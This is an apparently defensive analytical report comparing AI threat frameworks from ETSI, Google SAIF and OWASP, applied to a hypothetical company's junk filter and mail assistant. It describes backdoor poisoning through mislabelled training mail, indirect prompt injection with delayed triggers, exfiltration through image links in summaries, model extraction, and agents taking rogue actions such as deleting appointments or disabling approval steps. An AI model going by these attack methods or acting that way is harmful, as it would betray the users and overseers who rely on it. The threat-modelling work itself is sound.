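ETSI says in the report's scope that it will define an AI threat and show how it differs from any other, but no single sentence in the report does this. The definition has to be inferred from two passages. The first, taken from ETSI's older method for ordinary systems, TVRA (Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis), defines a threat as the potential cause of a harmful incident, consisting of an asset, a threat agent and something harmful that the agent does to the asset. The second lists the roles AI can have in this scheme: an asset, a countermeasure, a replacement for a human threat agent, or a specific threat against a known weakness. On this reading, an AI threat is an ordinary threat in which AI has at least one of those roles.

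This definition is very broad. Stealing the server that runs the junk filter would count as an AI threat, although ordinary physical security would address it. ETSI's explanation of why attacks on AI are harder to handle is more useful to an analyst. What a trained model has learned is an asset that someone can damage or steal. There is also no single correct output to test against, so small variations may hide a deliberate change. Damage is hard to reverse, because removing the effect of malicious training examples can require retraining with a large amount of reliable data.

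When AI is the attacker, ETSI argues that it changes the likelihood of an attack but not its impact. TVRA calculates risk as the product of the two:

risk = impact × likelihood

Impact is a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Likelihood is a weighted sum of five factors: knowledge of the system, time, expertise, opportunity and equipment. Stolen client invoices do the mail company the same damage whoever stole them, so the impact stays at 3. But if an LLM can write a thousand tailored emails overnight, the fraudster needs less time and expertise, so the likelihood goes up. ETSI's own example is a fraud in which someone used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000.

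The claim about impact seems too strong. ETSI itself lists easier exploitation of large amounts of data among an attacker's reasons for using AI. A thief with 100,000 stolen emails could use an LLM to search all of them for the one settlement letter that matters, which the thief might never find by hand. ETSI does accept that AI on the defender's side can change the impact. If the company can no longer handle its mail without the assistant, a failure will do more harm than before.

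### From a tree of threats to a set of relations

ETSI's older work on TVRA includes a tree of threats with four main branches: interception, manipulation, repudiation and denial of service. Data poisoning belongs to the manipulation branch, as a form of information corruption. This tree is a taxonomy whose core relation is "is a", as in "forgery is a manipulation".

ETSI points out that such a tree does not express multi-step attacks or trust well. Many attacks combine steps from different branches. For example, an attacker may have to intercept data before posing as someone else. Trust often runs in one direction, as in schools, which expect pupils to trust teachers but not the reverse.

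An ontology adds relationships that cross the branches. It has classes (such as "threat"), attributes that describe the members of a class, and relationships between classes. In one of ETSI's examples, ransomware belongs to the class "threat" and the subclass "denial of service", with file encryption as an attribute. Each relationship is written as a short sentence with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "threat agent enacts threat", and can be reversed, as in "threat is enacted by threat agent". RDF is a web standard for writing such sentences so that software can process them.

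ETSI also warns that most ontologies are incomplete because each covers one domain. A botanical ontology may record that the potato is related to the tomato, but it will not link the potato to poutine. Similarly, an ontology of the mail company's computers would not record that a client is involved in a lawsuit, which may be why someone wants that client's letters.

The report then expresses an ontology as an equation:

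*Y* = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + βₙ*X*ₙ + µ

*Y* is the domain that the ontology should explain, each *X* is a concept, each β is that concept's relationship to the domain, and µ is an error term for concepts nobody has identified. ETSI offers this only as an illustration. The analogy is loose because "threat agent" is not a number and nobody can estimate a coefficient for "enacts", but the error term is still useful because some concepts will be missing.

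A section on nouns and verbs is meant to help the reader move from ordinary language to formal terms. Its table lists eight words: intelligence, security, learn, knowledge, reason, think, thought and logic. The entry for "think" has no definition. ETSI's one substantive point here is that "intelligence" is a mass noun like "knowledge", so one can measure it only by comparing one intelligent entity with another. None of this helps much with the mail assistant. The terms that a threat model needs, such as asset and vulnerability, come from TVRA, so an analyst with little time can skip the table.

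### One threat written as a chain

The ontology centres on a diagram that ETSI adopted from TVRA. In the diagram, a system is an aggregation of assets, an asset may have a weakness, a threat agent enacts a threat, an exploit may lead to an unwanted incident, and a countermeasure provides protection. ETSI defines a weakness as a flaw in an asset, which becomes a vulnerability only when there is a threat that can exploit it.

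The table writes out the backdoor attack on the junk filter, in which a contractor labels junk with an odd footer as ordinary mail.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The mail system | is an aggregation of | the training mail, the filter, the LLM and the outgoing mail account |
| The training mail | has | a weakness: one person can change labels and nobody reviews the changes |
| A contractor | enacts | a threat: false labels on junk that carries the footer |
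| The false labels | exploit | the lack of review, which makes it a vulnerability |
| This exploit | may lead to | an incident: the retrained filter lets fake invoices through |
| Review by a second person | protects | the training mail |

Writing a threat this way takes longer than writing "backdoor poisoning", but a reviewer can see at once if a threat has no agent or a control protects no specific asset. If the company stores all its threats in this form, software can find, for example, which assets have a weakness but no countermeasure, or what else the same contractor could do. The results depend on what people recorded, so they will not include a threat that nobody thought of.

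The diagram also has no labelled relation that connects one threat to the next. The contractor gains nothing until someone sends an email with the footer, which is a second attack that depends on the first. ETSI explains this kind of dependency in prose, noting that a backdoor lets an attacker reliably carry out evasion later. Its absence from the diagram is odd, since multi-step attacks were one of ETSI's reasons for going beyond a taxonomy. An analyst who wants to record the dependency has to add a relation such as "enables".

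Putting an AI system in the contractor's place would not change the rows. According to ETSI, the difference is that an AI attacker can observe the result of its attack and adjust, and an AI countermeasure can do the same for the defence. For example, a fraudster's program could send fifty versions of a fake invoice and keep the wording that got a reply. ETSI adds that if there is only one way to carry out an attack and the defender can block it every time, intelligence will not help the attacker. This is an argument for controls that don't depend on wording. If the mail server blocks invoices to unknown addresses, the attacker can't get one that way, however the email is phrased.

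### Where threats arise, and who is involved

ETSI describes attacks on a model as attempts to make it do, learn or reveal the wrong things. "Do" covers evasion, "learn" covers poisoning and backdoors, and "reveal" covers theft of the model and of information about its training data. The report then describes where these attacks can start.

The first is data acquisition and curation. An attacker can add training examples, or change existing examples, their labels or possibly even their order, while the company collects, stores, processes or transfers the data. ETSI also counts any data used for later retraining as training data, so the corrections that the mail company's staff make every month need as much protection as the original archive.

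At the implementation stage, training on corrupted data produces a corrupted model. ETSI also describes ways to corrupt a model that do not involve the company's own data. Someone may edit the training code, which ETSI calls logic corruption. Ordinary precautions for software suppliers address this, but the damage spreads everywhere the resulting model runs. A company may also start from a model that was already poisoned.

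A compromised model does harm only once somebody deploys it or a model based on it. ETSI therefore tells the analyst to work out how a changed output would affect the rest of the system and its users. The same degree of error matters more in the LLM than in the junk filter, because a wrong output from the LLM could send a message in the company's name, while a wrong label from the filter hides or reveals one message.

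The last place a threat can arise is among the people who use the system. An attacker may flood a security analyst with false alarms so that the analyst stops trusting the tool. ETSI calls damage to trust in AI "reputational compromise" and treats it as a kind of attack on availability, since the organisation may stop using a system that still works. Users can also trust a system too much. For example, an AI antivirus program recognises only the families of malware in its training data, and a user who does not know this may assume that it will catch new ones. This mistake can happen without an attacker, so ETSI's account is somewhat wider than that of ATLAS, whose tactics all involve an adversary.

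The trust model has five classes of actor. ETSI illustrates them with a face-recognition login, and the right-hand column applies them to the mail assistant.

| Actor | Face-recognition login | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data owners | The organisation that deploys the login | The company |
| System or model providers | Software vendors | The LLM vendor, and the company's own engineers for the filter |
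| Training data providers | A service that labels pictures of faces | Staff who correct labels, and the contractor |
| Consumers | Employees who log in | Staff and the two partner firms |
| Outsiders | Insider threats, guests and external attackers | Anyone who can send the company an email |

The name "outsiders" is confusing because the class includes insiders. Its members can all influence the system's inputs, whether or not they have an account. One person can belong to several classes. Staff both use the filter and train it, so an employee with a grudge has two ways to do harm. The clients whose letters are in the training mail have no obvious class, although they might suffer most from a leak.

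The table ETSI calls a trust model lists the actors but not how far each should trust the others, even though ETSI had used one-sided trust to explain why a taxonomy is not enough. ETSI refers readers to a Microsoft guide for trust boundaries. The mail company would have to add its own rows, such as "the LLM does not trust outsiders".

### The 2025 edition

According to Cadzow, ETSI replaced the Industry Specification Group with a full Technical Committee, which first met in December 2023 and took over the group's programme. In March 2025 the committee republished the ontology under a new number and title, as ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). This edition says it "updates and extends" the earlier report and keeps much of its content.

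| | GR SAI 001 (January 2022) | TS 104 050 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Group Report, informative | Technical Specification, with requirements |
| Approved by | Industry Specification Group | Technical Committee |
| Definitions | Refers to the group's problem statement | Adds seven of its own, and refers to an international standard on AI terms |
| Requirements | None | Two |
| Method for scoring risk | Summarised | Left to TVRA |
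| Length | 34 pages | 28 pages |

The change of document type is mostly a formality. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, which ETSI marks with the word "shall", and this one has two. The first is that an analyst shall consider AI in relation to each element in TVRA's basic account of an attack: the threat agent, the attack, the weakness and the vulnerability. An auditor could check that a threat model has an entry for each element, but not how carefully the analyst considered it.

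Under the second requirement, an analyst must model an AI agent "in adversarial mode" as a specialisation of the threat agent, meaning a narrower class of the same kind. The 2022 report called it an instance, which in RDF means one member of a class. "Specialisation" is better because there are many AI attackers and they share properties that other attackers lack. ETSI lists these properties as the abilities to observe, react and learn, and a data model. The table of RDF terms still has no entry for the relation between a class and its subclass, so anyone encoding the requirement has to look up the term elsewhere.

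It is also unclear when an AI system is in "adversarial mode". If an injected email makes the mail assistant forward invoices to a stranger, one team might record the fraudster as the threat agent and the assistant as a compromised asset, while another might decide that the assistant has itself become a threat agent. ETSI's definitions include neither "adversarial mode" nor "AI threat".

The committee removed the sections on risk assessment and on ontologies for connected devices, along with the recommendations for further work. It seems to have edited the rest lightly. One sentence still refers the reader to clause 5 for risk management, although that clause now covers the threat landscape. The main evidence on attackers' use of AI is still a 2019 survey. More seriously, the section on attackers' objectives does not mention prompt injection, and ETSI still limits the subject to software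 for "specific, pre-defined" reasoning tasks. This describes the junk filter, but it is a poor description of an LLM that summarises mail, answers questions and sends replies.

Version 1.1.1 of TS 104 050 appears to be the latest. AI Standards Hub's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions*, an entry on a website that tracks AI standards, was last updated on 2 March 2026 and gives March 2025 as the publication date. The status of the older report, GR SAI 001, is less clear. GlobalSpec's *AI Threat Ontology*, a listing in a commercial catalogue, marks it as active and most current, but a catalogue is weak evidence of what ETSI has decided. ETSI's own wording also suggests that the report remains current. In ETSI's *Problem Statement* (2025), the committee writes that the new text "updates and replaces" its predecessor, whereas for the ontology it wrote only "updates and extends". GR SAI 001 has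 therefore probably not been withdrawn, although a report without requirements was never strictly "in force". A new threat model should cite TS 104 050, and cite the 2022 report only for material that the committee dropped.

### What an analyst gains, and where to find the rest

The main benefit of the ontology is consistent terminology. If the mail company, its LLM vendor and a partner firm all use "vulnerability" in ETSI's sense, they can combine their threat models without first agreeing on definitions. The relations are also suitable for software, but someone has to encode them first because ETSI provides them only as sentences and diagrams in a PDF. In the 2022 report, ETSI strongly recommended rewriting TVRA itself as an ontology and left that work to others.

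An analyst can't build a threat model from the ontology alone, because it doesn't list techniques, incidents or controls. ETSI's problem statement, TR 104 221, fills part of this gap by identifying the stages of a machine-learning system's lifecycle where confidentiality, integrity or availability is at risk in ways specific to machine learning. Training and deployment have all three risks, testing has only availability risks, and model design and software build have only the risks common to all software.

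The problem statement describes four types of attack (poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering) in more detail than the ontology does. For example, ETSI points out that when several parties keep their data private by each training a model on their own data and then combining the results, one dishonest party can corrupt the shared model directly. If the mail company and its partner firms trained a joint filter this way, each would depend on the honesty of the others. ETSI also includes some real cases, and cautions that many attacks in the research literature have never happened because attackers had no motive or reward.

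Another part of the document covers unintended failures, including bias from unrepresentative data. An analyst could place the junk filter that learns to discard mail in Portuguese here, a failure no ATLAS tactic covers. ETSI says that bias is not necessarily a security issue and may just mean that the system does not do its job.

For controls, Cadzow lists reports on mitigation strategies (TR 104 222), critical security controls for AI (TR 104 030) and securing the supply of data (TR 104 048). There is also a report on security testing (TR 104 066). A team that wants requirements can use ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) with its companion, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223, followed in January 2026.

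Incidents remain the weakest point. The newest documents listed on *TC SAI*, the ETSI committee's web page, include two on AI incident reporting, which set out a framework and a common container for reports. A shared format should eventually make incidents easier to compare, but an analyst who wants to know what attackers have already done to systems like the mail assistant still has to use a catalogue such as ATLAS.

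## Can the "GAIA Top 10" be traced, and what has Google published?

No public document called the "GAIA Top 10" can be traced to Google or anyone else, so nobody can check which ten threats it would contain. The best-known GAIA in AI is an unrelated benchmark from Meta and Hugging Face, which tests general AI assistants. An analyst who finds the title in a threat model should ask whoever cited it for a copy.

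Google has published other lists of threats to AI systems. The list in a 2023 red-team report has six entries, the risk list in SAIF has fifteen, and the list in a 2025 paper on agents has two.

### The red team's six attacks

In a July 2023 report, Google's AI Red Team named six types of attack: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdooring the model, adversarial examples (which NIST calls evasion), data poisoning and exfiltration. Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce material it was trained on, such as a client's letter, and exfiltration here means stealing the model.

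These six are now mainly of historical interest, since SAIF covers them all. They have no separate entry for an agent that misuses its tools, which is probably the mail assistant's most serious threat.

### The fifteen risks in SAIF

SAIF divides AI development into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. Google's *SAIF risk map components* defines twelve components within them, from the original data sources to the agent that acts for a user. Google's *Risks* describes fifteen risks and assigns the controls for each to the model's creator, its consumer or both. A creator trains or develops a model, and a consumer builds a product on one. The company that owns the mail assistant is therefore a consumer, but an employee who types a question into it is not.

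The third column below comes from Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, an interactive tour that follows each risk through the components.

| Risk | What happens | Where it enters | Who applies controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Poisoning | Someone adds, changes or deletes training data to degrade or steer the model | Anywhere the data goes, from its source to storage | Creator |
| Unauthorized Training Data | A developer trains a model on data it has no right to use for that model | Data intake, processing, and evaluation during training | Creator |
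| Model Source Tampering | Someone alters the model's code, dependencies or weights | Model code, training frameworks and weights | Creator |
| Excessive Data Handling | An organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than policy allows | Data sources without proper labels, and storage | Creator |
| Model Exfiltration | Someone steals the model itself | Storage and serving systems | Both |
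| Model Deployment Tampering | Someone alters the components that put the model into service | Serving systems | Both |
| Denial of ML Service | Excessive or costly queries slow the system or stop it | The application, and sometimes the model | Consumer |
| Model Reverse Engineering | Someone builds a copy from the model's inputs and outputs | The application | Consumer |
| Insecure Integrated Component | A flaw in a connected plugin, library or application lets an attacker in | The application and its plugins or agents | Consumer |
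| Prompt Injection | The model obeys instructions that someone put into its prompt | The model, by its nature | Both |
| Model Evasion | A slight change to an input produces a wrong output | The model, by its nature | Both |
| Sensitive Data Disclosure | The model reveals private training data, prompts or chat history | Several components, and the model by its nature | Both |
| Inferred Sensitive Data | The model works out private facts about people that were not in its training data | Several components, and the model by its nature | Both |
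| Insecure Model Output | The application passes on the model's output without checking it | The model, by its nature | Consumer |
| Rogue Actions | An agent uses its tools to do something unintended | Agents and plugins | Consumer |

The mail company is the creator of its junk filter and a consumer of the rented LLM, so it has to consider all fifteen risks. Four of them belong to the creator alone, but a company that only rented an LLM should still list them, because Google's last column shows who can apply the controls, not who suffers if they fail. If the vendor trains on poisoned data, the mail company's assistant misbehaves, and all the company can do is ask the vendor how it protects the data.

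One of those four assignments looks wrong. Google gives Excessive Data Handling to creators only, but it counts users' queries as user data, and a company that builds on another company's model often stores those queries. Google's own example is Samsung, which banned ChatGPT, another company's model, after employees leaked source code through their prompts. The mail company should therefore treat its logs of staff questions as its own responsibility.

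Several entries are easy to confuse with their neighbours. Model Exfiltration is the theft of the model's files, as when someone leaked Meta's Llama weights online, while Model Reverse Engineering requires only queries. The two need different controls, because limiting queries would slow a partner firm that is copying the junk filter but would not stop an employee from copying the weights from a server.

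Source tampering and deployment tampering differ in when the attacker gets in. Google illustrates source tampering with a malicious package that reached users of a test version of PyTorch, a popular library for building models. For deployment tampering, it cites a set of flaws in TorchServe, a tool for running finished PyTorch models. Source tampering also includes backdoors that an attacker builds into the structure of the neural network. These can survive full retraining, so the mail company could not count on removing one by retraining the filter on clean mail.

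Insecure Integrated Component and Rogue Actions both concern an assistant's connections to other software. Suppose the mail assistant has a calendar plugin that accepts any text without checking who sent it. That flaw is an Insecure Integrated Component. If the plugin is sound but the assistant has permission to delete every appointment, and does so after misreading a request, the risk is Rogue Actions.

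### What the map adds to the list

Google's tour marks the components where each risk is "introduced", "exposed" and "mitigated". This helps because a problem often appears far from where it could have been prevented. For example, spammers can poison the filter's training data through the button that staff use to correct labels. The company may notice only when invoices start to disappear, but the best places for a control are where labels are reviewed and where data is checked before training.

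Google's *SAIF Map* shows the same components in one diagram. The lower half follows a model's development and is mostly for creators, while the upper half follows a user's query through an application and is mostly for consumers. A team could copy the diagram, cross out the parts it doesn't have and label the rest with the names of its own systems. This would start to answer the question of what the team is working on, but it would still have to add its own data flows and trust boundaries.

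However, an analyst who reads only Google's entry on Prompt Injection would miss the advice that matters most for the mail assistant, which is to give the agent few permissions. This control limits the damage when an attack succeeds, but Google lists it under Insecure Integrated Component and Rogue Actions. For Prompt Injection, Google lists input checking, output checking, and adversarial training and testing, none of which is a complete defence. Google says the other two risks can make an injection far more damaging, so the analyst should read all three entries together.

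SAIF also covers unintended harm, which ATLAS leaves out. Rogue Actions can be accidental. In one of Google's examples, an agent shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike", which is almost the same as the case of the mail assistant that sends one client's contract to another. Unauthorized Training Data does not require an attacker either. Google cites AI-generated songs that Spotify removed in 2023 because they came from a model trained on unlicensed data.

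The junk filter that learns to discard mail in Portuguese still doesn't clearly fit any entry. Google's *Why SAIF?* places fairness under the company's separate practices for responsible AI.

Not all the cases under the heading "Real examples" are incidents, so they need the same caution as the case studies in ATLAS. The Llama leak happened, but the entry for data poisoning cites researchers who showed that they could pollute popular data sources cheaply. For reverse engineering, Google cites Alpaca, which a Stanford team built openly for research. ATLAS labels each case as an incident or an exercise, whereas an analyst who uses SAIF has to check each example's source to find out which it was.

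### The questionnaire and its report

Google's *Risk Self Assessment* has thirteen questions. The first is about how the organisation uses generative AI. Most of the others are about protections, such as whether the organisation has a complete inventory of its models and datasets, can detect tampering with them, and protects its applications against large-scale malicious queries. The last is about whether it builds or deploys agents that can act for users.

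According to *SAIF Risk Assessment*, Google's announcement of the tool, the user immediately gets a report that gives a reason for each risk and suggests controls. The report separates relevant risks from those the organisation has already mitigated. It repeats the related questions under each risk, so a reviewer can see which answers affected the result.

This is a quick way to start a discussion, which is all Google claims for it. The answers are not enough to establish that a risk has been "mitigated". Only one question, on whether the organisation does adversarial testing and training, bears on Model Evasion. A company that tested its filter once last year and a company that tests every week could both answer yes. Two questions bear on prompt injection, the one on adversarial testing and the one on agents, but no set of answers could show that a company has eliminated the risk.

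The links between questions and risks also have a gap. One question asks whether the organisation manages its data well enough to keep out sensitive, unauthorised or malicious material. It counts towards Unauthorized Training Data and Inferred Sensitive Data but not Data Poisoning, the most obvious risk from malicious training data. Five other questions do count towards Data Poisoning, so the report will still cover it, but the company should check that entry by hand.

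The questions are worded mostly for generative AI, so they fit the junk filter poorly. The one on malicious queries does apply well to the partner firms that could copy the filter, provided that whoever answers remembers to include the filter. Google does not collect the answers and disclaims liability for the results. If the report goes into a threat model, the company should attach its answers and the evidence for each, because nobody else has checked them.

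### Agents

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) reduces the dangers of agents to two key risks. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or policy-violating actions, and sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised revelation of private information. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, likes this framing for its clarity. He also quotes the paper's point that an agent's autonomy makes it both more useful and more dangerous. For the mail company, an assistant that can only draft replies is safer but saves less work than one that can send them.

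Google's *Focus on Agents* extends the SAIF map to cover agents and refers readers to the paper for a fuller discussion. It splits an agent into four parts, which the table shows for the mail assistant.

| Part | In the mail assistant | What Google warns about |
|---|---|---|
| Application and perception | Requests from staff, and the emails it reads along the way | Failing to separate the user's orders from untrusted text |
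| Reasoning core | The LLM, as it plans what to do | Outside text that changes the plan while the agent is still revising it |
| Orchestration | Its memory, its tools for searching and sending mail, and stored documents | Malicious entries in memory, deceptive descriptions of tools, poisoned documents |
| Response rendering | The summary on an employee's screen | Unchecked output that leaks data or runs code in the application |

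Shostack's four questions are a fair test of how close this comes to a threat model. The four parts answer "What are we working on?" for agents in general, and a team can adapt them to its own system.

The two key risks are outcomes rather than attack methods, so the details about each part are more useful for working out what can go wrong. For example, Google describes a rule hidden in a calendar invitation that opens the front door when the user later says an unrelated word. An email could similarly give the mail assistant instructions that take effect only when someone asks about invoices a week later. An analyst who looked only at what the assistant did on the day the email arrived would find nothing wrong.

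The last row of the table shows a gap in the mail company's sample threat model. If the assistant's summary links to an image on an attacker's server, and the image's address includes text from an invoice, an employee's computer may send that text to the attacker just by displaying the summary. Having a person approve every outgoing email wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant hasn't sent a message. The company also needs to block outside images in summaries.

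Google offers three controls in answer to the third question, on what to do. Users should approve any action that changes their data or acts on their behalf, agents should have only the permissions they need, and logs should let people audit what the agent did. Google applies all three to data disclosure as well as to rogue actions. In the list of fifteen risks, the entry on data disclosure includes none of them, so a team with an agent should use the extension too.

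The weakest answer is to the fourth question, whether the team did a good job. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions, including whether the organisation has tested the agent against prompt injection, but it sets no standard for how much testing is enough. It does not call risks "mitigated". Its report always shows both risks and sorts only the protections, into those in place and those that need consideration. This is more accurate than the general questionnaire's sorting, because a protected agent can still go wrong.

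It also includes a question about whether people oversee actions that involve critical systems or sensitive data. The mail company could answer yes because a person approves each message. However, one of the OpenClaw attacks turned off this kind of setting, and none of the questions cover whether the agent's own configuration can disable the approval step, so a reviewer should add one that does.

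### Who maintains the list now

Google's list now exists in two places because Google donated SAIF data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in September 2025. CoSAI is an industry group within OASIS Open, a consortium that develops standards and open-source software. Its charter (CoSAI, 2024) described SAIF as separate from the coalition's work, though Google could choose to contribute parts of it. According to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), the donation included the risk map, now called the CoSAI Risk Map, which the coalition will keep updating and expanding.

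CoSAI has more than 40 partners, according to OASIS Open, and its founding sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. These sponsors have not necessarily contributed to the map. Google still has considerable influence because its employee David LaBianca co-chairs the coalition's governing board with Omar Santos of Cisco, according to CoSAI.

Google donated data but kept its own site, where it still presents SAIF as a guide to fifteen risks, together with the questionnaires and the material on agents. Google's list and CoSAI's seem to have been identical at first. A working document by CoSAI (2025), dated 5 November and available in an unofficial mirror of CoSAI's files, lists the same fifteen risks under the same names. It also matches them to entries in ATLAS and other frameworks, but the working group calls those matches "best-effort" and not authoritative.

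Only CoSAI has publicly committed to updating its version, so that version is the better choice for a threat model that a team will revise over several years. The current files are in the coalition's public repository, secure-ai-tooling, and may already differ from the list on Google's site. Google's version is easier to read and comes with the tour and the questionnaires. A team can work from Google's site and then check the repository for risks that CoSAI has added or renamed.

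### How Google chose the risks

Google introduced SAIF in 2023 and describes it as an "externalization" of the framework it uses internally. It says SAIF draws on decades of experience with secure infrastructure, the knowledge of its product engineers and research by groups such as Google DeepMind. That is a serious basis, because few companies run AI systems on such a scale or see as many attempts to abuse them. But Google does not explain how it derived these fifteen risks from that experience, including which candidates it rejected, how many incidents lay behind each entry or who made the decision.

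An outsider therefore cannot repeat the selection to check it. A writer can cite SAIF to show that Google considers prompt injection a risk to AI systems, but not that it is one of the fifteen most important risks, because Google has not published a ranking. Data Poisoning comes first, but the order broadly follows the path from data to application, so its position is not evidence that it is the most common or most harmful attack. A team also cannot dismiss a threat because it is missing from the list.

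Google also sells products that address these risks. In its advice on SAIF, Google Cloud recommends an AI firewall to inspect everything that enters and leaves a model, and gives its own Model Armor as the example. The recommendation may well be good, but the mail company should still compare other products and ask whether it could get more protection, without buying anything, by removing the assistant's permission to send mail.

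A threat model that uses Google's list should give the name of the risk, the version and the date. For Google's site, that means the day the analyst consulted it, preferably with a saved copy. For CoSAI, it means the exact revision of the repository files. Evidence that a risk applies to the mail assistant has to come from elsewhere, such as a test of the assistant or a documented attack on a similar system.

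## What does the OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide cover, now that it is the AI Exchange?

The AI Exchange covers attacks on every kind of AI system, the controls against them, and a procedure for working out which attacks matter to a particular system. It also covers privacy. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the main page of the current site, gives the Exchange's length as over 300 pages. The Exchange applies to ordinary classifiers and even hand-written rules, so the mail company can use it for its junk filter as well as its rented LLM.

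The Exchange covers only threats to assets that a system has because it uses AI. These include the training data, the model, its input and output, and "augmentation data", which is whatever the system adds to the model's input, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents or an agent's memory. OWASP leaves the protection of an ordinary customer database to other guides. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* also limits the project to the security *of* AI, so it excludes a fraudster's use of an LLM to write fake invoices, which ETSI counts as an AI threat.

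### How the guide became the Exchange

Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer of the Dutch company Software Improvement Group, started the project in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. A year later it took the name AI Exchange to emphasise international collaboration. According to the trade news site CIO Influence, the Exchange drew on a threat model his employer already had. In March 2025 OWASP made the Exchange a flagship project, along with the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the better-known Top 10 for LLM Applications.

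Anyone can propose changes to the project's text on GitHub, but people have to apply to join the group of authors. OWASP says this group has more than 170 "carefully selected" experts, but its page for contributors does not give the selection criteria. The page credits 83 people from 25 countries by name. The list is probably incomplete, since OWASP invites anyone who is missing to add an entry. The public rules are mostly about conflicts of interest. Contributors should not promote commercial tools, should disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite, and must label work that AI materially helped to produce.

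The text has a CC0 licence, which waives copyright, so the mail company could paste OWASP's questions into its own template and rewrite them without crediting anyone. It should still record the date, because the site changes continuously and has no yearly edition to cite. OWASP also offers a PDF snapshot, which gives later reviewers an unchanged copy.

The project's role in formal standards is harder to judge. OWASP says that, through an official liaison partnership, it contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for the EU's AI Act. These self-reported page counts do not show how much of the text the committees kept. CIO Influence offers some outside support for van der Veer's personal role, calling him a key member of the security working group for the AI Act at CEN and CENELEC,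 the two European standards organisations besides ETSI, though the article reads like an announcement from his employer.

OWASP also promotes the Exchange by claiming that it "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy" and is informally the standard in its field. The charter states a more modest aim, to "drive standards" rather than set one. OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page lists NIST, MITRE, ISO/IEC and CoSAI among others under "collaboration and alignment", without distinguishing the bodies that work with the project from those whose documents the project tries to match. A company that follows the Exchange cannot claim on that basis to comply with any standard.

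### The threat model

OWASP sorts threats by where the attacker acts:

- **Through use.** The attacker sends input to the model and reads what comes back, as a partner firm does when it copies the junk filter. OWASP calls these input threats.
- **During development.** The attacker gets at the data or the model before the company puts it into service, for example by relabelling junk mail.
- **Against the running application.** The attacker breaks into the system in operation, without going through the model. An example is reading the staff's questions in a server log.

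It then combines these routes with the asset at risk and the property the attack harms. Confidentiality means only the right people can see the asset, integrity means nobody has altered it, and availability means it works when people need it. The table rearranges OWASP's AI security matrix to show all eighteen entries.

| What the attack harms | Through use | During development | Against the running application |
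|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the model's behaviour | Direct prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; evasion | Poisoned training data; tampering with the model; a poisoned model from a supplier | Tampering with the deployed model |
| Confidentiality of the training data | Disclosure in output; model inversion and membership inference | Leak from the development environment | |
| Confidentiality of the model | Extraction through queries | Theft from the development environment | Theft from the running system |
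| Availability of the model | Resource exhaustion | | |
| Confidentiality of the model's input | | | Leak of input |
| Any asset, any property | | Ordinary attacks on the development environment and suppliers | Output that carries a conventional attack; ordinary attacks on the running system |

The arrangement makes omissions easy to see. A team that has considered partners copying the filter through queries will find two other ways to lose the model listed in the same row, each calling for different controls. The input row is also a useful reminder that when staff paste confidential letters into their questions, those questions can leak from a log even if nobody attacks the model.

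The matrix has a gap, however. None of its entries is specific to augmentation data, although OWASP warns elsewhere on the same page that attackers can alter or steal it. For the mail assistant this includes the standing instructions and every email it retrieves before answering. An analyst who works only from the matrix could easily leave these out. (OWASP also labels the ordinary attacks on development as a runtime threat, which looks like a slip. The table puts them under development.)

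Some attacks need more than one entry. OWASP's example is an attacker who breaks into the training database, plants poisoned samples, and waits until the company has trained on them before sending the input that exploits them. The contractor's backdoor in the junk filter works the same way, so the analyst has to connect the development threat with the input sent later, during use.

### From a threat to its controls

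The matrix covers only threats. OWASP lists the controls in a second chart, which it calls the periodic table of AI security and arranges by the same assets and routes. The controls, whose names OWASP writes in capitals, fall into four broad groups: managing the organisation's security, making the model more resilient, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and limiting the damage.

The mail assistant's worst case, indirect prompt injection, falls in the first row of the matrix, where the asset is the model's behaviour, the property is integrity and the route is use of the model. OWASP's controls include INPUT SEGREGATION, which keeps untrusted text apart from instructions, and PROMPT INJECTION I/O HANDLING, which filters what enters and leaves the model. OWASP accepts that these can fail, so it adds LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE, which gives the model only the permissions it needs, and OVERSIGHT, under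 which a person or a fixed rule checks its actions. For the mail company, the last two mean that the model reading strangers' messages cannot send any, and that the mail server holds each reply until someone approves it.

Another row covers the confidentiality of the training data. The attacker again works by using the model, and the threat is membership inference, as in the partner's test with the settlement letter. To limit the exposure of sensitive data, OWASP suggests controls such as DATA MINIMIZE (train on less of it), OBFUSCATE TRAINING DATA (remove or disguise the sensitive parts) and SMALL MODEL (use a model with less capacity to memorise). Its controls on input and output also include OBSCURE CONFIDENCE, which means hiding or blurring the score. This suits the case well, because the partner's inference depends on the score. But the partners pay for a label with a score, so obscuring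 it would make the company's product worse.

OWASP warns in general terms that many controls are expensive, and that those that change the training process can have side effects on the model's ordinary performance. A team should therefore treat the controls in the periodic table as candidates and not try to implement every one in a row.

### Agents

OWASP calls a system agentic if its model can specify actions that the system performs without human approval of each one. By this definition, the mail assistant is agentic when it searches the archive unasked, but not when it drafts a reply for someone to approve. OWASP treats being agentic as a matter of degree, so a camera that opens a door is mildly agentic, and a system becomes more so as it also plans, runs in a loop and works without people.

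The Exchange has no separate list of threats for agents because OWASP reasons that the familiar attacks still apply but do more harm when a model can act. For example, it treats the hijacking of an agent's goal as the result of an attack, usually prompt injection, rather than a separate attack. This avoids listing the same event twice, but readers who want to know what is special about agents have to read an overview and then follow links to controls across the site.

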